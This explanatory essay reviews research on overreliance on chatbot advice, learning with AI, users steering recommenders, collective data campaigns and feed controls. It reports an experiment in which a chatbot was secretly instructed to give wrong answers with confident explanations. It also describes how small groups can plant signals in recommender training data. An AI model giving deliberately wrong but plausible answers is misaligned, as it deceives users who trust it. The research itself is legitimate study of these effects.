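Chatbots can give anyone a complete solution in fluent sentences, often with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when those solutions are wrong, using seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

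In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

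People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people consulted it (the overall drop of 14.3 points divided by 0.528, the share of puzzles on which they consulted it).

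Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In this case attitudes did predict behavior, since people who scored higher on a separate scale of trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term may be too strong, because they counted any acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, however long the person had thought about it. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, so some participants probably agreed with the chatbot because they had made the same mistake. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the 79.8% figure.

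Following the chatbot could also have been a sensible policy. Participants chose whether to consult it, and many may have known from experience that such systems usually get short puzzles right, but nobody had told them that this one would be wrong half the time.

### Getting people to check

Designers often try to prevent overreliance by showing an explanation or a confidence level with each answer. In the meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some explanations may still help, since this result is an average over many designs. But an explanation is only useful if people can tell a good one from a bad one, and Shaw and Nave's participants usually accepted wrong answers that came with reasons.

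Money and feedback had a larger effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, a randomly assigned group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the control group rejected 20.0%. It also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers (92.2% versus 87.6%), so its members became more selective, not just more suspicious.

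Incentives and feedback only partly protected people from the chatbot's wrong advice. They raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, but they also raised it from 42.4% to 64.2% when people worked without the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group given incentives and feedback, compared with about 12 in the control group. The estimates without the chatbot rely on one puzzle per person, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between those two drops, but the first group's drop is clear.

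Feedback like this is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. The runner won't find out whether she needed the week of rest, because she can't see what would have happened if she had raced.

Another idea is to have people answer before they see the advice. If the runner had written down her own plan first, she would at least notice when the assistant disagreed with her, and could look for the reason. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, everyone who revised an estimate had answered first, and they generally moved less than halfway towards the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot straight away, and they usually adopted its answer. The tasks were too different to show that the order matters. Answering first could also make underreliance worse, since Logg and colleagues' participants would have been more accurate if they had moved further.

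### When the advice gets better

Several of these numbers probably don't apply to today's best models. The admissions model missed by 22 percentile points, and people saw the true result after every prediction. Someone who asks a strong assistant an everyday question will notice fewer errors, because the assistant makes fewer and nobody shows them the right answer afterwards. They should therefore be less likely to abandon it.

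The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly predate current chatbots, so its averages are a poor guide to how well people and AI perform together now. The arithmetic still applies, though, and people have to meet a higher standard as models improve. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person with the final say has to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to improve on it. Even someone who corrects every error will make the results worse if they also spoil 2% of the right answers. When an AI is this accurate, it may be better to have people check only the cases where they know something the AI doesn't, or where a mistake would do serious harm.

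Shaw and Nave deliberately set a high error rate, about 50%, so their experiments provide little evidence of how often people are harmed in ordinary use. They do show that many people miss errors when errors are common. Rarer errors might be even easier to miss, because someone who has checked a hundred answers and found them all right has little reason to check the next one.

### Working without the assistant

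Relying on a machine that is always right can still leave people worse off if they later have to work without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment took place in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in autumn 2023 and included four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version and some without AI.

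KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but its users later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised alone. A tutoring version, which gave hints without giving away the answer, raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as those who had practised alone. The hints largely prevented the harm, but practice scores overstated how much students learned with either chatbot.

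*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects within about 15 minutes, based on three randomized trials with a total of 1,222 adults. One group could use GPT-5 while solving a series of problems, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which people could skip.

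| Trial | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 people and the control group 43, so more of the weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. In that trial, the gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

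How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning.

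These trials don't show that people lost an ability they already had. The control group had just had more practice working alone, which could explain much of the gap. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so skipping is a weak measure of how readily they would give up on something they cared about. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over months of use.

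AI help can also teach people. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The contrast with Liu and colleagues' results may be partly due to their control group, which saw the correct solution after each mistake.

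More accurate models may still harm people's learning. Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the solution to every problem in advance, so its help was reliable, but people still did worse afterwards. A model that can solve more problems also gives people more chances to skip practice.

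## Do people change their behaviour to steer recommendations?

The people in those experiments decided what to do with a machine's output, but people who use a feed can also try to change what it shows them next. Suppose the runner is curious about a video on knee surgery but swipes past it because she doesn't want a week of surgery videos in her feed. She is steering her recommendations, and a system that treats her swipe as a lack of interest will be wrong about her.

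Many people report changing their behaviour to steer recommendations, and experiments show that people act differently when they think a machine is learning from them. It is much less clear whether steering gets them better recommendations.

### Skipping a cat video

The naive user described earlier picks whichever behaviour is best right now. In the model that Cen and colleagues use, a steering user looks further ahead. She has a belief about how the algorithm turns her behaviour into recommendations, and she behaves in whatever way she expects to give the highest total over all T recommendations:

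Total = U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Here Z₁ is the first item, B₁ is her response to it, and so on. Each response affects both how much she enjoys the current item and which items follow. If T = 1, there are no later items to influence, so she behaves like a naive user.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a cat video but skips it to avoid a feed full of cats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching the video is worth 2 to her and skipping it is worth 0. If she watches, she expects every later video to be about cats and worth only 1, because she will tire of them. If she skips, she expects a mixed feed worth 1.5 per video. With nine more videos to come, watching gives 2 + 9 × 1 = 11 and skipping gives 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so she skips. With only three to come, watching gives 5 and skipping gives 4.5, so she watches.

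Her choice depends on what she believes about the algorithm as well as on her taste. If she thinks the system learns only from likes, she can watch the video without clicking "like" and expect a total of 2 + 13.5 = 15.5. But if the system learns from viewing time, it will show her the cats and she will end up with 11, less than if she had skipped the video.

The model makes two testable predictions. Users who steer their recommendations should behave differently if their beliefs about the algorithm change, and also if they learn that recommendations will follow, while naive users should behave the same in both cases.

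### The music player

Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with their music player. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

Half the participants, chosen at random, expected personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, the researchers also randomly gave each person one of three descriptions of the system. Some read that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing about weighting. This made six groups (a 3-by-2 design), all of which heard random songs.

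People who read that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, counting both likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time mattered. Those given no information were in between, about three ratings from either group. The description of listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read it rated fewer songs than those given no information. They probably already assumed that music services learn from likes, and used the buttons less when they thought this one worked differently.

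Expecting personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and make 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause. They spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to sort through more songs and give the system more to learn from.

The results for listening time were weak. Users who think listening time counts and want to steer their recommendations should let their favourites play and cut the rest short, which would make their listening times more spread out. The spread grew in the group that read about listening time and shrank in the group that read about likes, but both changes could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Average listening time didn't differ significantly between the three descriptions.

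Cen and colleagues doubt that people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess that the promise of recommendations was being tested. People also changed behaviours that nobody had mentioned, such as clicks on the other controls. The changes differed by age, too. Expecting recommendations led to 5.6 extra quick skips among people under 35, compared with 1.3 among older people.

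This reply works better for the promise of recommendations than for the descriptions of the algorithm. If people rated songs to improve their own recommendations, reading that likes mattered should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. It didn't, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. Some people may have cooperated with whatever measurement they read about, or carried over habits from Spotify. The effect of the promise is better evidence of steering, although the promise may also have made people pay more attention to the task.

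The promise of recommendations led to 4.7 extra ratings among people who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users. This is also consistent with steering, because frequent listeners have more to gain from good recommendations.

### What people say they do

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clear steering, 28% described none and 25% gave unclear answers. These percentages are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share of steerers varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

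The answers themselves are more convincing because they are specific. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to get more punk. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a link from a friend won't affect their recommendations. Another leaves the room while YouTube plays things they may not like, to keep the system from inferring their taste.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 Americans about TikTok and found that nearly 60% did something to shape their feeds. The most common methods were watching what they wanted more of (21%) and giving explicit feedback such as likes and follows (17%). Around 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record their viewing. Some would watch things they found embarrassing, and others would explore new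 topics or watch videos they didn't want more of in their feeds. TikTok's records would therefore miss some of these people's interests.

Both surveys used paid online participants, who may think about tracking more than most people do. The TikTok sample was also older than TikTok users in general.

### Why minority tastes may have to be exaggerated

Haupt and colleagues also explain why steering might burden people with unusual tastes more. They model it as a signalling game, in which users know their own tastes and the recommender has to infer them from what users do.

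In the model, the platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. A new user then sees a mixture of videos and chooses which to watch, and the platform uses her record to decide what to show her from then on. The platform has exactly the same goal as its users, so any harm in the model comes from the difficulty of communicating. But the platform is naive, because it assumes that users simply watch the videos they prefer.

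In the main example, a majority and a somewhat smaller minority both enjoy mainstream videos. Each group also likes a kind of video that the other dislikes, say football for the majority and folk dancing for the minority. Suppose a minority user enjoys 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of folk-dancing videos. Watching a video she likes is worth 1, watching one she dislikes is worth −1, and the later recommendations are worth twice as much as a single early video. The platform later shows her folk dancing if she has watched any folk dancing, or if she has watched neither football nor mainstream videos. Otherwise it shows her football.

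The platform decides what to recommend after a new user has watched very little. If she watches only what she likes, there is a 26% chance that she will have watched at least one mainstream video and a 74% chance that she will have watched no folk dancing. The chance of both is 0.26 × 0.74 = 19%, and in that case the platform gives her football. This never happens if she skips every mainstream video. Skipping them lowers her average payoff by 0.3 in the early phase, but avoiding the football feed raises it by 0.19 × 2 × 0.9, or about 0.35, so she is slightly better off pretending not to like mainstream videos.

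Other minority users face the same choice, and their steering makes her problem worse. Once they all skip mainstream videos, watching one becomes a sign of being in the majority, so the next minority user has to skip them too. Haupt and colleagues prove that with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the other members of her group watched honestly. Majority users don't need to steer in this example.

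In the published solution, minority users also watch every folk-dancing video, including the ones they dislike. Under the rule above, this extra watching gains them nothing, since skipping mainstream videos already gets them the right feed. Watching a bad folk-dancing video early on would help if the platform showed football to everyone who hadn't yet watched any folk dancing, because it would put folk dancing on their record. Some TikTok users describe doing this, including one who carefully finishes videos in the "correct" category even when not interested in them.

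Personalization isn't obviously worth this trouble. If the platform showed everyone mainstream videos, both groups would enjoy 90% of what they saw and nobody would have a reason to steer. Haupt and colleagues also suggest that a platform could promise to ignore mainstream viewing, show new users more informative videos, or assume that minorities are larger than they appear in the data. The last option can hurt other users, because the platform will put more of them in the wrong group.

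### Teaching a machine to be fair

In these models, people change their behaviour to improve their own recommendations. A set of bargaining experiments suggests that they will also do so to benefit other people, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

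In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, which they believed came from an AI or another participant. About half knew their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group, but about the same share of the fair ones.

They may have wanted better offers for themselves later, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 recruits, adding a group who knew that only others would meet the AI they trained. This group still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the people training an AI for themselves.

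The sacrifice was small. Participants received 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. The training groups may also have behaved differently because they felt watched. They saw a picture of a webcam in every round, meant to remind them about the training, and the control group didn't.

The change in behaviour can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants came back to play again, knowing that their choices wouldn't train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept up their changed behaviour. If feeds have the same effect, someone who starts skipping videos to steer their recommendations might continue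 out of habit, even after forgetting why they started.

People don't seem to calculate much when they change their behaviour to steer a system. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to offers, in some cases their own. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they rejected unfair offers anyway. People care about what a machine learns from them, as the steering model assumes, but they probably work out the consequences less carefully than it assumes.

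### Steering as a group

People also try to influence each other's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, for this purpose. One person can rarely have much effect on a large platform, but a coordinated group might.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a theory of such groups in 2023, under the name of algorithmic collective action. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, a share α of the population agrees on how to change its data, and a firm then trains its model on a mixture:

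Training data = α × the group's changed data + (1 − α) × everyone else's data

Members of a group can plant a signal by adding an agreed feature to their data and pairing it with the outcome they want the model to predict. This can work for a tiny group if the feature is rare in other people's data.

For example, suppose an online marketplace trains a model on a million listings, and 1,000 sellers each add the same odd phrase to one listing and label it "vintage". If only 100 other listings contain the phrase, all without the label, then 91% of the listings with the phrase are labelled "vintage". A well-trained model will learn the connection, even though the group supplied only 0.1% of the data. If the phrase also appears in 50,000 other listings, the group's share of listings with the phrase falls to 2% and the model won't learn the connection.

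Later papers add some complications:

- Groups can get in each other's way. In the formulas of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), groups that pair the same signal with the same outcome help each other, while groups that pair it with different outcomes work against each other.
- Mistakes by members matter, especially mistakes in the labels. *Sync or Sink* (2025) therefore suggests that organizers may sometimes do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a larger one.
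- A group's absolute size matters as well as its share of the population. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable for this reason.
- People can free-ride, a classic problem of collective action that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes also arises here. A fan gets the benefit of a successful campaign whether or not she took part.

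### Where to put a song in a playlist

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated a campaign by fans who wanted a streaming service to recommend a new song. They used a million real Spotify playlists and a model that the streaming service Deezer had released and used for its own recommendations. Each simulated fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else. The model then trained on all the playlists and recommended songs for playlists it hadn't seen.

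They measure success by amplification, which is the share of new playlists that get the song as a recommendation divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means that the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' numbers. The results depend heavily on where the fans put it:

| Position of the song | 0.02% of playlists changed | 0.1% changed | 0.2% changed |
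|---|---|---|---|
| Same place in every playlist (best of five tested) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Random place | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Right after the playlist's rarest song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

For a group with 0.02% of playlists, an amplification of 22.8 means the model recommends the song for about 0.46% of new playlists. The highest amplification was about 25, for a group with 0.025% of the playlists. In that case, the song got about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data.

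The rare-song trick works because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. Thousands of different songs may already follow a hit, but almost half of the tracks in the data appear only once. If a fan puts the new song right after one of these rare tracks, the model has little evidence for recommending anything else next. The model also recommends only its top few songs for each playlist, so a song that is a slightly plausible choice for every playlist is never recommended. Fans do better if they make it a very strong choice for a few playlists.

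Larger groups can instead place the song just before popular ones, so that their efforts add up in similar contexts. This starts to work at about 0.1% of playlists and reaches an amplification of 10 at about 2%.

Fans need to know which songs are rare, but the platform doesn't give them its training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried using public stream counts from 2024 to estimate which songs were rare, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of the playlists still got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% got about half.

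Other listeners lost little in the simulation. Even when the group had more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the cases where the model recommended it. No artist lost much more than the others. But a star's fans, or one person with thousands of playlists, could use the same trick, and that would make inequality between artists worse.

A real campaign might also be less effective than the simulated one, because the simulation ends when the model recommends the song. In practice, people would then hear the song, and if most of them skipped it, the company would have new evidence against recommending it. The company could also look for sudden, coordinated changes to playlists.

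### Boosting what the system has missed

Some groups want to help other users find things that the system would otherwise hide. Fedorova and colleagues cite TikTok campaigns in which readers deliberately interact with books by marginalized authors. The researchers' model shows how these campaigns can help even if participants don't personally want the books.

The model represents users' tastes as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform can't learn the whole table, so it keeps only the strongest patterns. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. If n users all give one item a rating of r and rate nothing else, and no one else rates that item, the strength is r√n.

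Suppose 100 readers rate a bestseller 5 and have no interest in a niche book, while 4 other readers rate the niche book 5 and have no interest in the bestseller. The bestseller pattern has a strength of 5 × √100 = 50, and the niche pattern has a strength of 5 × √4 = 10. If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 15, it loses all information about the niche readers' tastes and recommends them the bestseller.

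Now 25 of the bestseller's readers decide to help by giving the niche book a rating of 4. The two strengths become about 51 and 20, so the platform keeps both patterns. The four niche readers are better off because they get their book, and nobody is worse off, since the 25 helpers rated the bestseller higher and still get it.

This works only if the right number of helpers take part and they choose the right rating. If only five take part, the second strength is about 13 and the platform still drops it. If the helpers rate the niche book 6, the platform will recommend it to them instead of the bestseller. If all 100 take part with a rating of 4, the second strength falls to about 8, because almost everyone who likes one book now seems to like the other, and the platform can hardly distinguish the two audiences.

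The platform also gains in this model. Its recommendations become more accurate, and the helpers increase engagement, which benefits the platform if engagement is one of its goals. So users may see their campaign as a protest against the algorithm even though it benefits the company.

Fedorova and colleagues also used data from Goodreads, a book review site, to simulate a campaign in which 80% of readers with mainstream tastes added niche titles to their shelves. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers, so this is stronger evidence that the mechanism works than that real campaigns succeed.

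### When steering goes wrong

Steering is most likely to benefit an individual user who knows which behaviour the system learns from and can change it with little effort. Cen and colleagues told participants which behaviour mattered, but platforms rarely explain this so clearly, so users develop their own theories. The study didn't test whether steering improved anyone's recommendations.

Some of users' theories about how recommendations work are probably wrong. Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users which of two videos they would watch to get more sports content. Most chose a beard-cutting video in one case and a weight-loss video in another. More than half of the explanations for choices like these relied on traditional ideas about what men and women watch. If a system hasn't learned to connect beard videos with sports, someone who watches them to get sports will get more beard videos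 instead.

Users can also send the opposite signal to the one they intend. Someone might reply angrily to a post to show that she doesn't want to see posts like it. But Twitter's 2023 code could weight replies heavily, so her reply could have brought her more of them. Muting the author would have been a better choice.

Steering can mislead the company even when the user is right about how the recommender works. The participant who pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated may well get more punk, but the company now has a false record that they enjoy the song, which could affect what other punk fans hear. The company could correct for this if it knew who was steering and why, but a like meant to steer recommendations looks the same as one given out of enjoyment.

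Steering also makes it harder to compare algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm and finds that people click "like" more often. The company would normally take this as a success and give the new algorithm to everyone. But people may like its recommendations less and be clicking "like" more often to get different ones.

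## What do feed controls and written instructions achieve?

Besides swiping past a surgery video, the runner can press "Not interested", block the word "surgery" or, on some platforms, write that she wants fewer medical videos. Good controls would make steering less necessary, because someone who can ask for what she wants doesn't need to hide what she enjoys. How well a control works depends largely on whether the software treats it as a fixed rule or weighs it against the rest of her record.

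### Five kinds of control

| Kind | Example | Does it bind the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Pressing "Not interested" | No, the system weighs it against other evidence |
| Filter | Blocking a word | Yes, for posts that match |
| Reset | Clearing the interests that the system has inferred | Only at first, because the system then infers new ones |
| Switch | Choosing a feed without profiling | Yes, while that feed is on |
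| Instruction | Writing "fewer medical videos" | Usually not, the system weighs it too |

Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists examples of most of these. Some controls combine a binding instruction with a signal. Pressing the X on a Facebook post hides that post and also trains the system to show fewer like it. The "Hidden Words" filter removes suggested posts with certain words in their captions or hashtags. Meta's example is a vegetarian who lists "meat" and "steak", though a photograph of a steak captioned "dinner" would presumably still appear.

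Other controls do less than they appear to. TikTok lets users adjust how much they see of a topic, but Trattner notes that the company explicitly says this won't eliminate the topic. Instagram's reset clears a user's recommendations, but later behaviour personalises them again. If the runner resets her feed and lingers on two knee videos the next day, she could soon be seeing as many of them as before, and the reset will also have removed the mountain races from her feed.

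A switch that turns off personalization is easier to trust, but it removes the benefits along with the problems. People also use chronological feeds less. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites Twitter's finding that users it kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts per day. It also cites Meta's 2020 experiments, in which partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The drop could mean that the feed is worse or that people waste less time, but either way a company that sells advertising has a reason not to make such a feed the default.

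### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

The best-known test of feed controls is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 audit of YouTube by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, the button sent a different one of YouTube's own forms of feedback for each of four groups, and nothing for the control group.

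People in the control group had therefore rejected videos too, but YouTube didn't know. This matters because unwanted recommendations can fade on their own when someone stops watching a topic, and a simple before-and-after comparison would give the button credit for that. Engadget reports the share of unwanted recommendations that each form of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
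|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted recommendations the control group got, a group of the same size would have got 57 using the most effective button and 89 using the least effective.

According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable defence of "Don't recommend channel", which is labelled as applying to only one channel. It is a weaker defence of "Not interested", because the label doesn't specify what people are rejecting. Someone who presses it on a golf video might mean that video, that golfer or golf in general.

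Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, and DataEthics.eu reports that 39.3% of them felt the controls had no effect. This is understandable for the weaker buttons, because a person who would otherwise have seen ten unwanted videos would still see about nine and would have no way of knowing that one had been removed.

### Later audits

A year later, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) came to a very different conclusion about "Not interested". The study used sock puppets, scripted accounts that pose as users. The accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried different ways of getting it out of their recommendations, and "Not interested" clearly worked best.

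YouTube may have changed between the two studies, but the difference between bots and people could also explain much of the gap. A sock puppet's history contains little besides the unwanted topic, and it never watches another video on that topic, as a curious person might. Mozilla's volunteers had ordinary, mixed histories and kept using YouTube. The sock puppet results are therefore probably a better guide to what the button can do under ideal conditions, and Mozilla's to what it did for people in 2022.

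*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) audits TikTok's mobile app and improves on the usual sock-puppet method by cloning accounts, so that several copies share the same initial history. The researchers can then use a different control on each copy and compare the feeds. The paper also points out that a measurable change may still be much smaller than users expect. A drop from 20 surgery videos a day to 17 might be statistically clear, but most people who choose "Not interested" want a larger drop than that.

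### Asking in one's own words

Until recently, most controls only helped people remove things from their feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) classes most of today's tools as moderation and notes that newer systems let people influence the ranking itself. Language models have made this kind of control much easier to offer.

Instagram launched the Your Algorithm feature for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page by June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that users see an AI-written summary of the interests Instagram has inferred and can type in topics they want more or less of. A recommended post may carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change their preferences.

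Recommenders store a person's tastes as lists of numbers, which nobody can usefully read or edit. The summary puts those tastes into words. In a post that Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, Instagram explains that language models can now name a cluster of similar content, for example "men's fashion". The runner could see that the system lists "knee surgery" among her interests and remove it, whereas before she could only guess what it had inferred.

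Facebook got its own version of "Your Algorithm" in October 2026. Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* that users can describe what they want in ordinary language and that the software may ask follow-up questions. Meta says the recommendations adapt within the same session.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, instead takes requests through public posts, using a feature called Dear Algo that came out in February 2026. Each request lasts three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to PPC Land. This suits someone who wants more tennis during a tournament better than it suits the runner, who may not want to tell her followers that she is worried about surgery. *Social media's next evolution*, from Ammon News, reports that Threads added another tool, Your Algo, on June 16.

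The companies also chose to limit these tools. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that Instagram's users couldn't ask for fewer advertisements. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that users also couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, a strange omission if the aim is to give people what they ask for.

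The requests are also less binding than they can sound. Trattner reports that Meta combines the written instructions on Facebook with its existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the feature as a way to opt in or out of topics, which could suggest that opting out is final.

An instruction can stop working in such a system even if the user never withdraws it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feed scores each video on past behaviour and subtracts 4 if the user has asked for less of that topic. A knee video with a score of 8 drops to 4, below a race video with a score of 6. Over the next week the runner watches a few knee videos that still appear, which raises the behavioural score of similar videos to 11. They now score 7 after the subtraction and rank above the race video again. A filter would have removed the knee videos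 whatever their score.

### Bonsai and MySky

Some research systems give people much more power than this. Most of them run on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Princeton Engineering says that Bonsai, which its researchers helped build, can run only on a decentralized platform like Bluesky.

With Bonsai, a user describes the feed she wants in a few sentences. A language model turns this description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, which she can edit. The system fetches posts from those sources, and a language model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matches her request. The system removes posts that score 0, which means "never show", and ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions she chooses.

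The last step uses a weighted Borda count, in which posts earn points for their place in each ranking. The calculation doesn't use how long the user spent on earlier posts. Suppose there are three posts, and a post gets 2 points for coming first in a ranking, 1 for second and 0 for last. Post A is the most relevant, the second most popular and the oldest. Post B is the second most relevant, the most popular and the newest. With equal weights, A gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points and B gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If relevance counts four times as much as popularity or recency, A gets 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 and B gets 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so A moves to the top.

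El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users for a median of 11 days in summer 2025. The participants built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to remove or reduce something. Annotators compared posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be posts the system should have excluded. So even a system that relies only on instructions doesn't follow them perfectly. The annotators didn't rate the users' ordinary feeds in the same way, so we can't tell how much of an improvement 70% is.

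One participant liked being able to press "like" without worrying about what it would do to her feed. This is the best argument for such systems, since it frees people from having to steer their feeds through their likes. But participants found some wishes hard to put into words. One couldn't describe her sense of humour very well. Another felt bad about writing explicit rules for which types of news to see, despite admitting to creating an echo chamber in ordinary feeds. Several wanted to combine instructions with examples or with learning from behaviour.

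MySky, a Bluesky feed, instead has a settings panel that shows users each stage of the ranking. The feed has over 60,000 daily users, according to AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026). DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show a panel in which 30% of candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others.

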